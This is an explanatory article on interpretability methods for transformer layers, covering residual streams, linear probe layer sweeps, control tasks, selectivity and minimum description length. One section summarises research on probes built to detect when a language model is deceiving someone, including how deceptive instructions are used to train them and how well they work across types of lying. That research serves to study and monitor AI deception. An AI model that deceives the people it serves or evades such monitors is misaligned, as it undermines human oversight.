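# Probing, attention analysis and hidden-state clustering: three ways to find out what transformer layers do

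## What a transformer layer computes and what can be measured in it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and revises those numbers in a stack of layers. The layers have much the same design, but each has its own weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers choose the design but don't decide what a particular layer will end up doing. Finding that out is one of the tasks of interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do.

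Researchers have several ways of examining a layer without changing it. They can train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property of the text from the layer's vectors. They can look at attention patterns, which record how much the layer drew on each token when it updated each of the others. Or they can sort the layer's vectors into clusters and track how the clusters change with depth. These methods measure different things, and understanding the differences requires some knowledge of how a layer works.

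### One token through one layer

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The keys to the cabinet", where each word is one token. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table. Older designs then add a second vector that marks the token's position. Most current models instead bring in position later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Each position has its own vector, which keeps the same number of entries throughout the model. The hidden state is the vector for one position after a given layer.

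A layer is one block of the transformer: an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither step replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions for layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

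where h stands for the hidden states at all positions. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Both surveys leave out normalization, a rescaling of the vectors that real models also perform, because it matters little for following the additions.

The attention step contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each position. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it may draw on. Each comparison yields a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with one row per position,

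$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

$$\text{head output} = (AV)\,W_O$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_head is the dimension of each query. M blocks any position the head may not use, and W_O is a final learned matrix that maps the result back to the dimension of the hidden state.

Suppose an attention head is updating one position and has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three positions it can draw on. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.107. The attention weights are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the value vectors at the three positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335). Real value vectors have dozens of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

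The full table of weights for one head on one input is its attention pattern, with a row for each position that receives an update and a column for each position that supplies information. An input of five tokens gives a table of 25 weights. The widely used Transformers library returns one table per head in every layer, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 of them for a single prompt. Each table shows where a head draws information from but not what it carries across. Zhang and colleagues separate the query and key matrices, which determine the first, from the value and output matrices, which determine the second.

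After attention, the MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it longer, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original length. Only attention moves information between positions, so if the hidden state at "cabinet" reflects the word "keys", an attention head must have moved that information there. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

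To finish the example, suppose the hidden state entering the layer is (3, 1) and W_O leaves the head's result, (0.755, 0.335), unchanged. Adding this result to the hidden state gives (3.755, 1.335). If the MLP then computes an update of (−0.5, 0.2), the layer outputs (3.255, 1.535), which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "cabinet" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a competent model will score "are" above "is".

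All this adding has a consequence for anyone who wants to credit a layer with something. Written out from the start, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

that is, the embedding plus every update so far. The residual stream therefore gives information a direct path from any layer to any later one, a point that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses. A researcher who finds the plural of "keys" in the hidden states after layer 20 has not shown that layer 20 put it there. Layer 3 may have done so, with seventeen layers leaving it alone.

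Layers within one model can also differ. According to Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* page, the first layer of Tencent's Hy3-preview has an ordinary feed-forward step, while each later layer has 192 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. By default, each later layer sends every token to eight of these experts and to one additional expert that all tokens share. The result still goes into the residual stream, so the same measurements can be made at each depth, but they may compare layers with rather different components.

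### Encoders, decoders and "layer 0"

Much of the early work on transformer layers studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder model, so each position can use information from every other position, before or after it. Its developers hid random tokens in a text and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence follows another (Hugging Face, *BERT*). Most language models that generate text today are decoder-only models, which learn to predict the next token. In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, because later positions contain the tokens the model is learning to predict.

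The mask M in the attention formula enforces this. If the third position in the example above came later in the text than the position being updated, the mask would remove its score of 0 before the softmax. The remaining scores of 2 and 1 would then give weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the third weight would be exactly zero.

In BERT, the hidden state at "keys" can contain information about "cabinet", but in a decoder-only model it can't at any layer, because "cabinet" comes later. A probe for a property of the whole phrase therefore has to read the hidden state at "cabinet" or later. The half of each decoder attention pattern above the diagonal is also always empty. The two kinds of model train on different tasks too, so a finding about BERT's upper layers may not hold for those of Llama, Meta's family of decoder-only models.

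A smaller problem is that papers number layers differently. Some use "layer 0" for the embeddings. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) does this, and so counts 27 places to read the residual stream in Gemma 3 1B, a model with 26 layers. Others, including *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), use "layer 0" for the output of the first layer. The Transformers library puts the embeddings first in its list of hidden states, so layer 20 in Nepal and colleagues' clustering is at index 21 in that list.

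An off-by-one difference in layer numbering matters because the embeddings are the last point at which no position has received information from another. Leung trained a probe to tell positive from negative sentiment, and it classified every held-out example correctly at layer 0. In Leung's numbering, layer 0 is the embeddings, before any layer has run, so the tokens alone were enough to predict the sentiment. If "layer 0" had meant the first layer's output, the same result would not have shown whether that layer had computed the sentiment.

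### Four questions in one

"What does this layer do?" can mean at least four things: what information is present in the hidden states after the layer, where the layer moves information from and to, how it regroups the tokens by making some vectors more alike and others less, or what the model's output depends on. The first three questions call for observation, and each has a method that suits it.

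Linear probes test whether a layer's hidden states contain particular information. A researcher chooses a property, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural, and trains a linear classifier or regression to predict it from the frozen hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable at that layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes probing as choosing a linguistic task and then training a supervised model on annotations for it. Because the researcher has to choose the property first, probing can't find properties that nobody thought to look for.

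Attention patterns are evidence about how information moves between tokens. In the example, a large weight in the row for "cabinet" and the column for "keys" means that the head took much of its weighted sum from "keys". Researchers can see this without labels, but they can't tell from the weight alone whether the head carried over the plural, the meaning of the word or something else.

Clustering is the natural tool for studying how layers regroup tokens. It groups hidden states by distance and, again, needs no labels. Tokens that share a cluster in an early layer may be in different clusters in a later one. A researcher can measure this change by comparing the clusters at two layers with a score such as normalized mutual information (NMI), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the groupings agree more.

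These observations don't show what the output depends on. A probe might recover the plural at "cabinet", and a head might put most of its weight on "keys", yet the model might be just as likely to write "are" without that head because a second head carries the same information. A researcher can say that the model used the information only if removing or changing it alters the output in the expected way. Two kinds of intervention are commonly used to test this. In ablation, the researcher removes or zeroes a part of the model, such as a layer, a head or a direction in the hidden states, and checks how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes to match.

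Nepal and colleagues ablate a whole layer by setting all the weights and biases in its attention and MLP steps to zero, so that the layer adds nothing and the hidden state passes through with at most some rescaling. Patching often does the reverse, restoring an activation to repair a behaviour. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, describes how studies commonly assign a role to a part of a model by showing that removing the part damages a behaviour, that a linear probe recovers task information from its activation, and that putting the activation back undoes the damage.

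The surveys agree that observation alone gives weak support for causal claims. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* recommends adding interventions to probing to strengthen that support. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that flags deceptive reasoning, where only a targeted intervention can establish whether the flag was a false alarm. Interventions can also mislead researchers, though. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate for the part a researcher has disabled, which can make a layer look less important than it normally is.

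Interventions also take more computation. Nepal and colleagues needed between 4 and 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor to remove each layer in turn and retest the model, depending on the model and the test. Their clustering needed a single pass through the model for each task. A whole-model summary is any measure that describes how representations change through the model with one number per layer or pair of layers. One of its attractions is that it takes little computation.

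The other argument for summarizing the whole model is that a summary avoids the limits of probes and attention patterns. According to this argument, probes suit classification and require researchers to choose a property in advance, and each attention pattern describes only one prompt.

Each premise is partly true, but weaker than it sounds. A probe can be a regression that predicts a quantity, and researchers can average attention weights over thousands of prompts. Clustering needs no labels, but researchers still have to choose the number of clusters, the layer to compare against and the text to run. The resulting curve tracks how the hidden states regroup. If it bends sharply at layer 20, researchers need an ablation to find out whether the output depends on that layer.

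## Training a linear probe on every layer

A linear probe experiment measures how accurately a linear classifier can predict a property of the text from the hidden states at each layer, and plots that accuracy against depth. Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layers the hidden states can be used to predict whether the subject of a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. The procedure has seven steps.

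1. Choose the property and its labels: here, 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one.
2. Build a labelled dataset of, say, 5,000 phrases. Singular and plural subjects should appear equally often with singular and plural last nouns ("The key to the cabinets"). Otherwise the probe could score well by reading the number of the last noun.
3. Choose the token position: in a decoder-only model, usually the last token.
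4. Run the model on every phrase and store the hidden state at that position after each layer. The model's own weights stay frozen.
5. Fit a separate logistic regression to each layer's hidden states, using about 80% of the phrases.
6. Test each probe on the remaining 20%.
7. Plot the test accuracies in order of depth. This is the layer sweep.

Logistic regression multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and converts the total into a probability:

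$$p(\text{plural} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose training on one layer produces the weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.5, and a new phrase has the hidden state (1.2, 0.4). The score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 0.82. That is above 0.5, so the probe predicts a plural subject. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the probe has one weight for each.

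Training looks for weights that make the correct labels probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to minimize as

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

for N sentences s with labels y. If the phrase in the example really has a plural subject, it adds 0.20 to the sum before averaging. If the subject is singular, the probe was confidently wrong and the phrase adds 1.70. The last term is a penalty on large weights, which tend to fit accidents of the training set. Researchers tune its strength, α, on a third group of examples called the development set.

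The development set is also the place to choose the best layer. Probing 32 layers gives 32 noisy accuracies, and the highest is partly due to luck. *LUMOS* (2026), which probes models for whether an answer is correct, therefore picks the layer that does best on development questions and reports how that layer's probe performs on separate test questions.

### Where the accuracy rises

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, used layer sweeps to find out which layers bring in information from far back in a long text. They compared seven small 18-layer models. One used full (ordinary) attention in every layer. The other six alternated full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. In three of these models, the alternate layers used a sliding window, so each position could draw only on a fixed number of recent tokens.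 In the other three, they were recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state.

The researchers hid one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and ended the text with a question about the number. They made 10,000 such texts and, for each layer, trained a probe on 80% of them to predict the number from the hidden state at the last token. They tested the probes on the remaining texts, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

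They plotted the gain at each layer, which is the probe's accuracy there minus its accuracy at the previous layer. The table gives accuracies for two of the models, with the gains in brackets. Layer 0 is the output of the first layer. In the sliding-window model, the odd-numbered layers have full attention.

| Layer | Full attention throughout | Alternating with a 128-token window |
|---|---|---|
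| 7 | 14.5% (+0.4) | 39.2% (+26.6) |
| 8 | 16.5% (+2.0) | 33.1% (−6.1) |
| 9 | 47.7% (+31.2) | 76.6% (+43.5) |
| 10 | 95.3% (+47.6) | 61.5% (−15.1) |
| 11 | 92.8% (−2.5) | 75.8% (+14.3) |
| 12 | 92.3% (−0.5) | 69.1% (−6.7) |
| 13 | 89.6% (−2.7) | 85.0% (+15.9) |

All the large gains in the second model come at full-attention layers, as expected, because the 128-token window in its other layers can't reach a number thousands of tokens back. The recurrent models are better evidence, because their recurrent layers could in principle carry the number over any distance. In the model with Mamba-2 layers, a recurrent design, accuracy still jumped from 15.1% to 61.7% at one full-attention layer and from 53.6% to 78.2% at the next. Qiao and colleagues also limited the full-attention layers to roughly the last 2,000 tokens, which made the hybrid models much worse at predicting words that depend on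 distant text. Limiting the other layers made little difference.

They also tried other classifiers on the model with full attention throughout. At layer 10, logistic regression reached 95.3% and a small neural network reached 91.2%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the label of the examples closest to it, reached only 13.8%, barely better than guessing. So a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state could recover the number almost perfectly, but the distances between hidden states were almost no help in identifying it. Any method that relies on those distances could miss such a property.

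*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a differently shaped curve for an eight-layer model trained on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. The model learned to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, never the state of the board. The researchers trained probes at every layer to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held one of the player's own pieces or held an opponent's piece. Accuracy rose with depth and did not decline after the middle layers.

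### Why the peak often comes in the middle

Probe scores for all seven of Qiao and colleagues' models peaked between layers 10 and 13 and then declined. The score for the model with full attention throughout fell from 95.3% to 74.9% by the last layer, and the Mamba-2 model's fell from 78.2% to 35.8%. Many other sweeps show the same rise and fall.

The rise is easy to explain, because attention heads have to bring information to the position that the probe reads, which can take several layers. The decline is harder to explain. Qiao and colleagues suggest that later layers mix the retrieved information into more abstract representations, which simple classifiers separate less well. Their test allows another explanation. The last layers prepare the next token, and the eight possible numbers, 31415920 to 31415927, differed only in the final digit. Unless the tokenizer treats the whole number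 as one token, the next token is the same for all eight. The model can retrieve the final digit when it reaches that position, so keeping the eight numbers distinct in its last layers before then would do little to improve its predictions.

When a probe's accuracy declines, the model may still have the information, either in the same hidden state in a form that a linear probe reads less well, or at another position where later tokens can retrieve it. A peak in accuracy also doesn't show where the model uses the information.

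The peak can also move when researchers change how they collect the hidden states. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how common a word is, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. They ran each word through the models alone, inside the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the resulting hidden states. Words on their own gave later peaks and more uneven curves. With context, the curves were much flatter and stayed at 80–90% of their peak through large parts of the network, so the exact position of the best layer means little.

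The main score was selectivity, which is a probe's raw score minus the score a probe gets on shuffled labels. By selectivity, the last layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the five decoder models, the last fifth of the layers contained under 1% of the best layers. The choice of score mattered more for the five encoders, where the last fifth contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by raw score.

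In many sweeps the middle layers are the most informative, but for some properties probe accuracy peaks in late layers, as it did for the Othello board. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) describes probes that predict a numerical score in the prompt, using the hidden state at the score's token. In every model tested, these probes did poorly in the first third of the layers and best in the last third.

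### Choosing the property in advance

A layer sweep covers every layer but tests for only one property, which the researcher has to name before collecting any data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, treats this requirement as inherent to probing. Researchers can probe only for properties that have labelled datasets, which often exist only in English. They are also more likely to choose properties they already expect to matter, which can bias their conclusions.

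Even for an obvious property, the choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe finds it. According to Du and colleagues, the researchers who built the first Othello model used nonlinear probes to recover the board from it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later showed that a linear probe could do it by labelling the pieces "mine" and "theirs", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black and white. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

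The problem is worse for a property as loosely defined as deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes meant to detect when a model is deceiving someone. To train one, a researcher gives the model a factual statement as its reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The standard instructions are to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. The probe learns to tell from the hidden states which instruction the model was given. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

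The pair of instructions defines deception in this method, and it affected the probes' performance far more than the choice of layer did. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the tokens they read and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. The researchers tried only three layers of Gemma (20, 25 and 31), so a full sweep might give the layer a larger share.

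The choice of pair can turn a useless probe into a moderately good one. Natarajan and colleagues score probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. On one test of lying under pressure, the probe scored 0.374 with the standard pair and 0.697 with a pair written about dishonesty under pressure.

Across ten tests, the standard pair averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best specialized pair for each test raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. They also wrote new test scenarios for 16 types of deception. The probe designed for a given type beat the standard one for 12 types but ranked among the top three for only eight. Probes for white lies, evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks and false alarms gave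 highly correlated scores, so the model may not represent some of these types separately.

Researchers can test many properties at once to avoid relying on a single choice made in advance. Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a separate probe for every combination of their 58 properties, ten models, three ways of collecting hidden states and all layers. This let them compare properties, which probing for one property can't do. They summarized each curve by its centre of mass, an average depth that gives more weight to layers with higher selectivity. Word frequency was centred in earlier layers than concreteness and emotional tone, and the order was broadly similar across models. Testing many properties makes it less likely that an important one is missing, but researchers still have to choose them, and these 58 were all ones that psychologists had already measured or that researchers could count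 in collections of text.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, went further and let the probe invent categories. They gave it only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on). Inside the probe were 32 unlabelled classes, each with its own row of weights, W_i. The probe calculated a score for each class and combined them:

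$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\right)$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials sum to 7.389 + 1 + 0.368 = 8.757, and the probability of "yes" is 8.757/9.757, or 0.90. The phrase goes into the first class, which has the highest score, although no label defines that class. Without further constraints, such a probe may put nearly everything into a few classes. The researchers therefore added one penalty for using too few classes overall and another for spreading a single phrase's probability across several classes.

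Some of the resulting classes were familiar. On ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers instead of transformer layers, the probe separated people from other entities. On BERT, it picked out dates and organizations but grouped people with countries and nationalities. On both, it grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with words like "first" and "second" and apart from larger numbers, a distinction few researchers would have thought to test for.

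These classes only partly matched the human annotators' categories. On BERT, agreement was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained directly on the annotators' categories and 0.23 for putting everything in one class. Michael and colleagues also combined the layers before probing, so their results don't show at which depth each category appears. They still had to choose the yes-or-no question, so the method reduces the need for a prior choice but doesn't remove it.

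*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) instead removes the need to choose a classifier. Zhou and Srikumar found that the same classifier's accuracy on one task could vary by about 8% between training runs. Their method starts with every labelled example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters that share a label. Each cluster covers all the space between its points, and the method rejects any merger that would make the new cluster overlap with one that has a different label. When no more mergers are possible, the number of clusters measures how tangled the labels are. If there is one cluster per label, linear boundaries can separate the labels completely.

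For 17 parts of speech, four of the five models Zhou and Srikumar tested produced exactly 17 clusters. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, produced 1,487, and as expected, a linear classifier could not fit the training examples perfectly, though it got 99.97% of them right. The method also works layer by layer. In a 12-layer BERT model, the smallest gap between clusters with different labels first grew and then shrank with depth, as did the accuracy of the best classifier they could find. They could therefore reproduce the usual shape of a layer sweep without training a probe. But DirectProbe still needs labels, so it doesn't solve the problem of prior choice.

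### Quantities and free text

The other objection, that probes suit only classification, is wrong about quantities. A regression probe leaves out σ and uses the weighted sum itself as its prediction:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h_\ell + b$$

Training minimizes the squared errors, usually with the same penalty on large weights, which makes the probe a ridge regression. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. If the true values are 8, 10 and 12 and the probe predicts 8.5, 10 and 11.5, R² is 1 − 0.5/8, or about 0.94. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. Tikhomirova and Wulff used ridge regression for all their properties, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses it to predict place and time.

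In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used both kinds of probe on the same problem. They gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and trained regression probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. On these artificial questions, the best probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998, and half its predictions were within about 2.3% of the true number. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19%. The probes also depended on notation, and one trained only on ordinary decimals reached an R² of just 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation.

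The regression probe was precise, but it couldn't reliably rank numbers that were close together. In the example, 5.7 × 10² is 570, less than 2% below 580, and the probe's typical error is larger than that gap. For numbers within about 15% of each other, its predictions ranked them no better than chance. Yuchi and colleagues then trained a classification probe on the last token of the question to predict which number was larger. It was right 94–99% of the time, depending on the model. The models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time, so information can be decodable from the hidden states without reaching the output.

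Free text is difficult to probe. A linear probe takes one vector at a time and has a fixed set of outputs, but a written explanation has many acceptable wordings, so there is no single label to predict. The explanation also runs over many tokens, each with its own hidden state, and the information of interest may appear at one token and be gone by the next. Researchers get around this by reducing the text to one vector and one label. *LUMOS* pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, reads the hidden state at the last token and trains the probe to predict only whether the answer is correct. Natarajan and colleagues average the hidden states over most of the reply. Both approaches discard whatever distinguishes one correct answer from another, or one part of a reply from the next.

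Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, instead split a task into parts and designed a probe for each. They trained 12-layer models on invented facts about 1,000 entities and asked, for example, which of Alice, Bob and Chloe was the tallest. Some models answered directly. Others first wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which listed the relevant heights. An answer probe read the last token of the question and predicted the winner. A fact probe read the token for each name and predicted that person's height. Using both probes, a researcher can investigate separately at which layer the model has retrieved a fact and at which it has reached a conclusion.

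The design works because every name and every value in this artificial language is a single token, so each probe has an obvious position and label. When the answer was a sorted list, the answer probe predicted only its first item. To probe an ordinary essay the same way, someone would have to decide which facts and conclusions to look for and at which words.

In the models that answered directly, the answer couldn't be decoded from the early layers. It became decodable through the middle layers and was easiest to decode near the output. In the models that wrote out their steps, it was decodable at every depth, because the steps were already in the text when the hidden states were probed. Pengmei and colleagues then replaced single hidden states with ones from a run on an altered question and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the models that answered directly,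 the drop was largest in layers 1 to 7 and shrank in the deeper layers, where the answer was easiest to decode.

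## Checking what a successful probe shows

Suppose the probe for plural subjects classifies 88% of the test phrases correctly at layer 12. Belinkov asks whether a similar score, 87.8, is high or low, and the answer depends on what it is compared with. If half the phrases have plural subjects, guessing gives 50% and the probe looks good. If 85% have singular subjects, a probe could score 85% by always answering "singular". Researchers can also compare the score with an upper limit, such as an estimate of how well people do the task or the score of a separate model trained for it without freezing any layers. If that model reaches only 90%, the probe is close to the limit.

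Even a score that remains high relative to these baselines can be misleading. The probe may have learned the task from its training data, using little information from the layer. The dataset may make the labels easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the property. Or the layer may contain the information while the model's output doesn't depend on it.

### Untrained models and random labels

One simple check is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and train the same probe again. Hewitt and Liang made this comparison for ELMo in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using a linear probe to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A random layer scrambles the embeddings but doesn't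 erase them, so the probe can still identify the word, and most words are nearly always the same part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang invented the control task to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used it everywhere the word appeared, so "cabinet" might always be a verb and "keys" always a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

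| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the large neural network gained 0.1 points of accuracy and lost 21.5 points of selectivity. Shrinking its hidden layer recovered about half of the lost selectivity with almost no drop in accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the large network did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

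Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the embeddings. If individual words predict a property well, comparing layers by raw accuracy may therefore place the peak too early.

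Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech in the same way, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. The original version suits properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences.

Researchers can adapt the idea to test for a suspected shortcut by randomizing the labels in a way that preserves it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a particular hidden state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Hidden states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position.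 A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, so any advantage the original probe has over it must come from something else. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its method replaces the classifier with a prompt, which another of its tests suggested is a very selective probe. Yet the method predicted random parts of speech with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. A control task requires identifying each word and matching it to its random label, and hidden states help with the first step. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own learning.

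### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. The sender transmits a small first batch without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on that batch, use it to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For K possible labels and B batches, the first of which has n₁ examples, the total is

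$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(\text{label}_j \mid h_j)}$$

where h_j is the hidden state for example j and q_b is the probability from a probe trained on all the batches before batch b.

Suppose there are eight phrases with singular or plural subjects. Without a probe, the labels take 8 bits to encode. With a probe, the first two labels take 2 bits. If the probe then gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, they add 0.64 bits. If the retrained probe gives each of the last four a probability of 0.95, they add 0.30, for a total of 2.94 bits. With random labels, the probabilities might be 0.5 and then 0.6, for a total of 6.95 bits. A probe that eventually memorized the random labels could still reach high accuracy, but its poor early predictions would raise the total.

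This is roughly what Voita and Titov found with ELMo. At the first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones 515. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten.

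Accuracy also changed with the random seed that set the probe's starting weights. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on the second. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the ranking. The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, warn that a gap of about half a percentage point in a pilot study may mean there is no real difference. Many neighbouring layers in a sweep differ by no more than that.

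Voita and Titov also replaced the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random ones. The two random layers had almost identical description lengths on all seven tasks, whereas the trained layers usually differed. In a layer sweep, a difference between layers may therefore be better evidence that the model learned something than a high score. Description length still seems to be less widely used than selectivity, which Tikhomirova and Wulff used as their main score in 2026.

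### The case for a powerful probe

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define what a hidden state R encodes about a property T as mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average loss on new examples can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a minimum for the mutual information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits then shows that the hidden state contains at least 0.6 bits about the subject's number. A neural network probe with a loss of 0.2 bits raises that minimum to 0.8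 bits, which is closer to the true value however complex the network is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the layer encodes the property or the probe merely learned the task, because the probe can learn the task only if the hidden state contains the information.

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they replace control tasks with control functions, which remove something from the hidden state before probing. Theirs swaps each hidden state for a plain embedding of the same word, discarding the context. The gain is the information lost in the swap:

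$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimated how much more information BERT's representations contain about grammar than plain word embeddings do, in 11 languages. BERT's contain more about parts of speech in only five of the languages. They contain more about grammatical relations between words in all 11, but by at most 12%.

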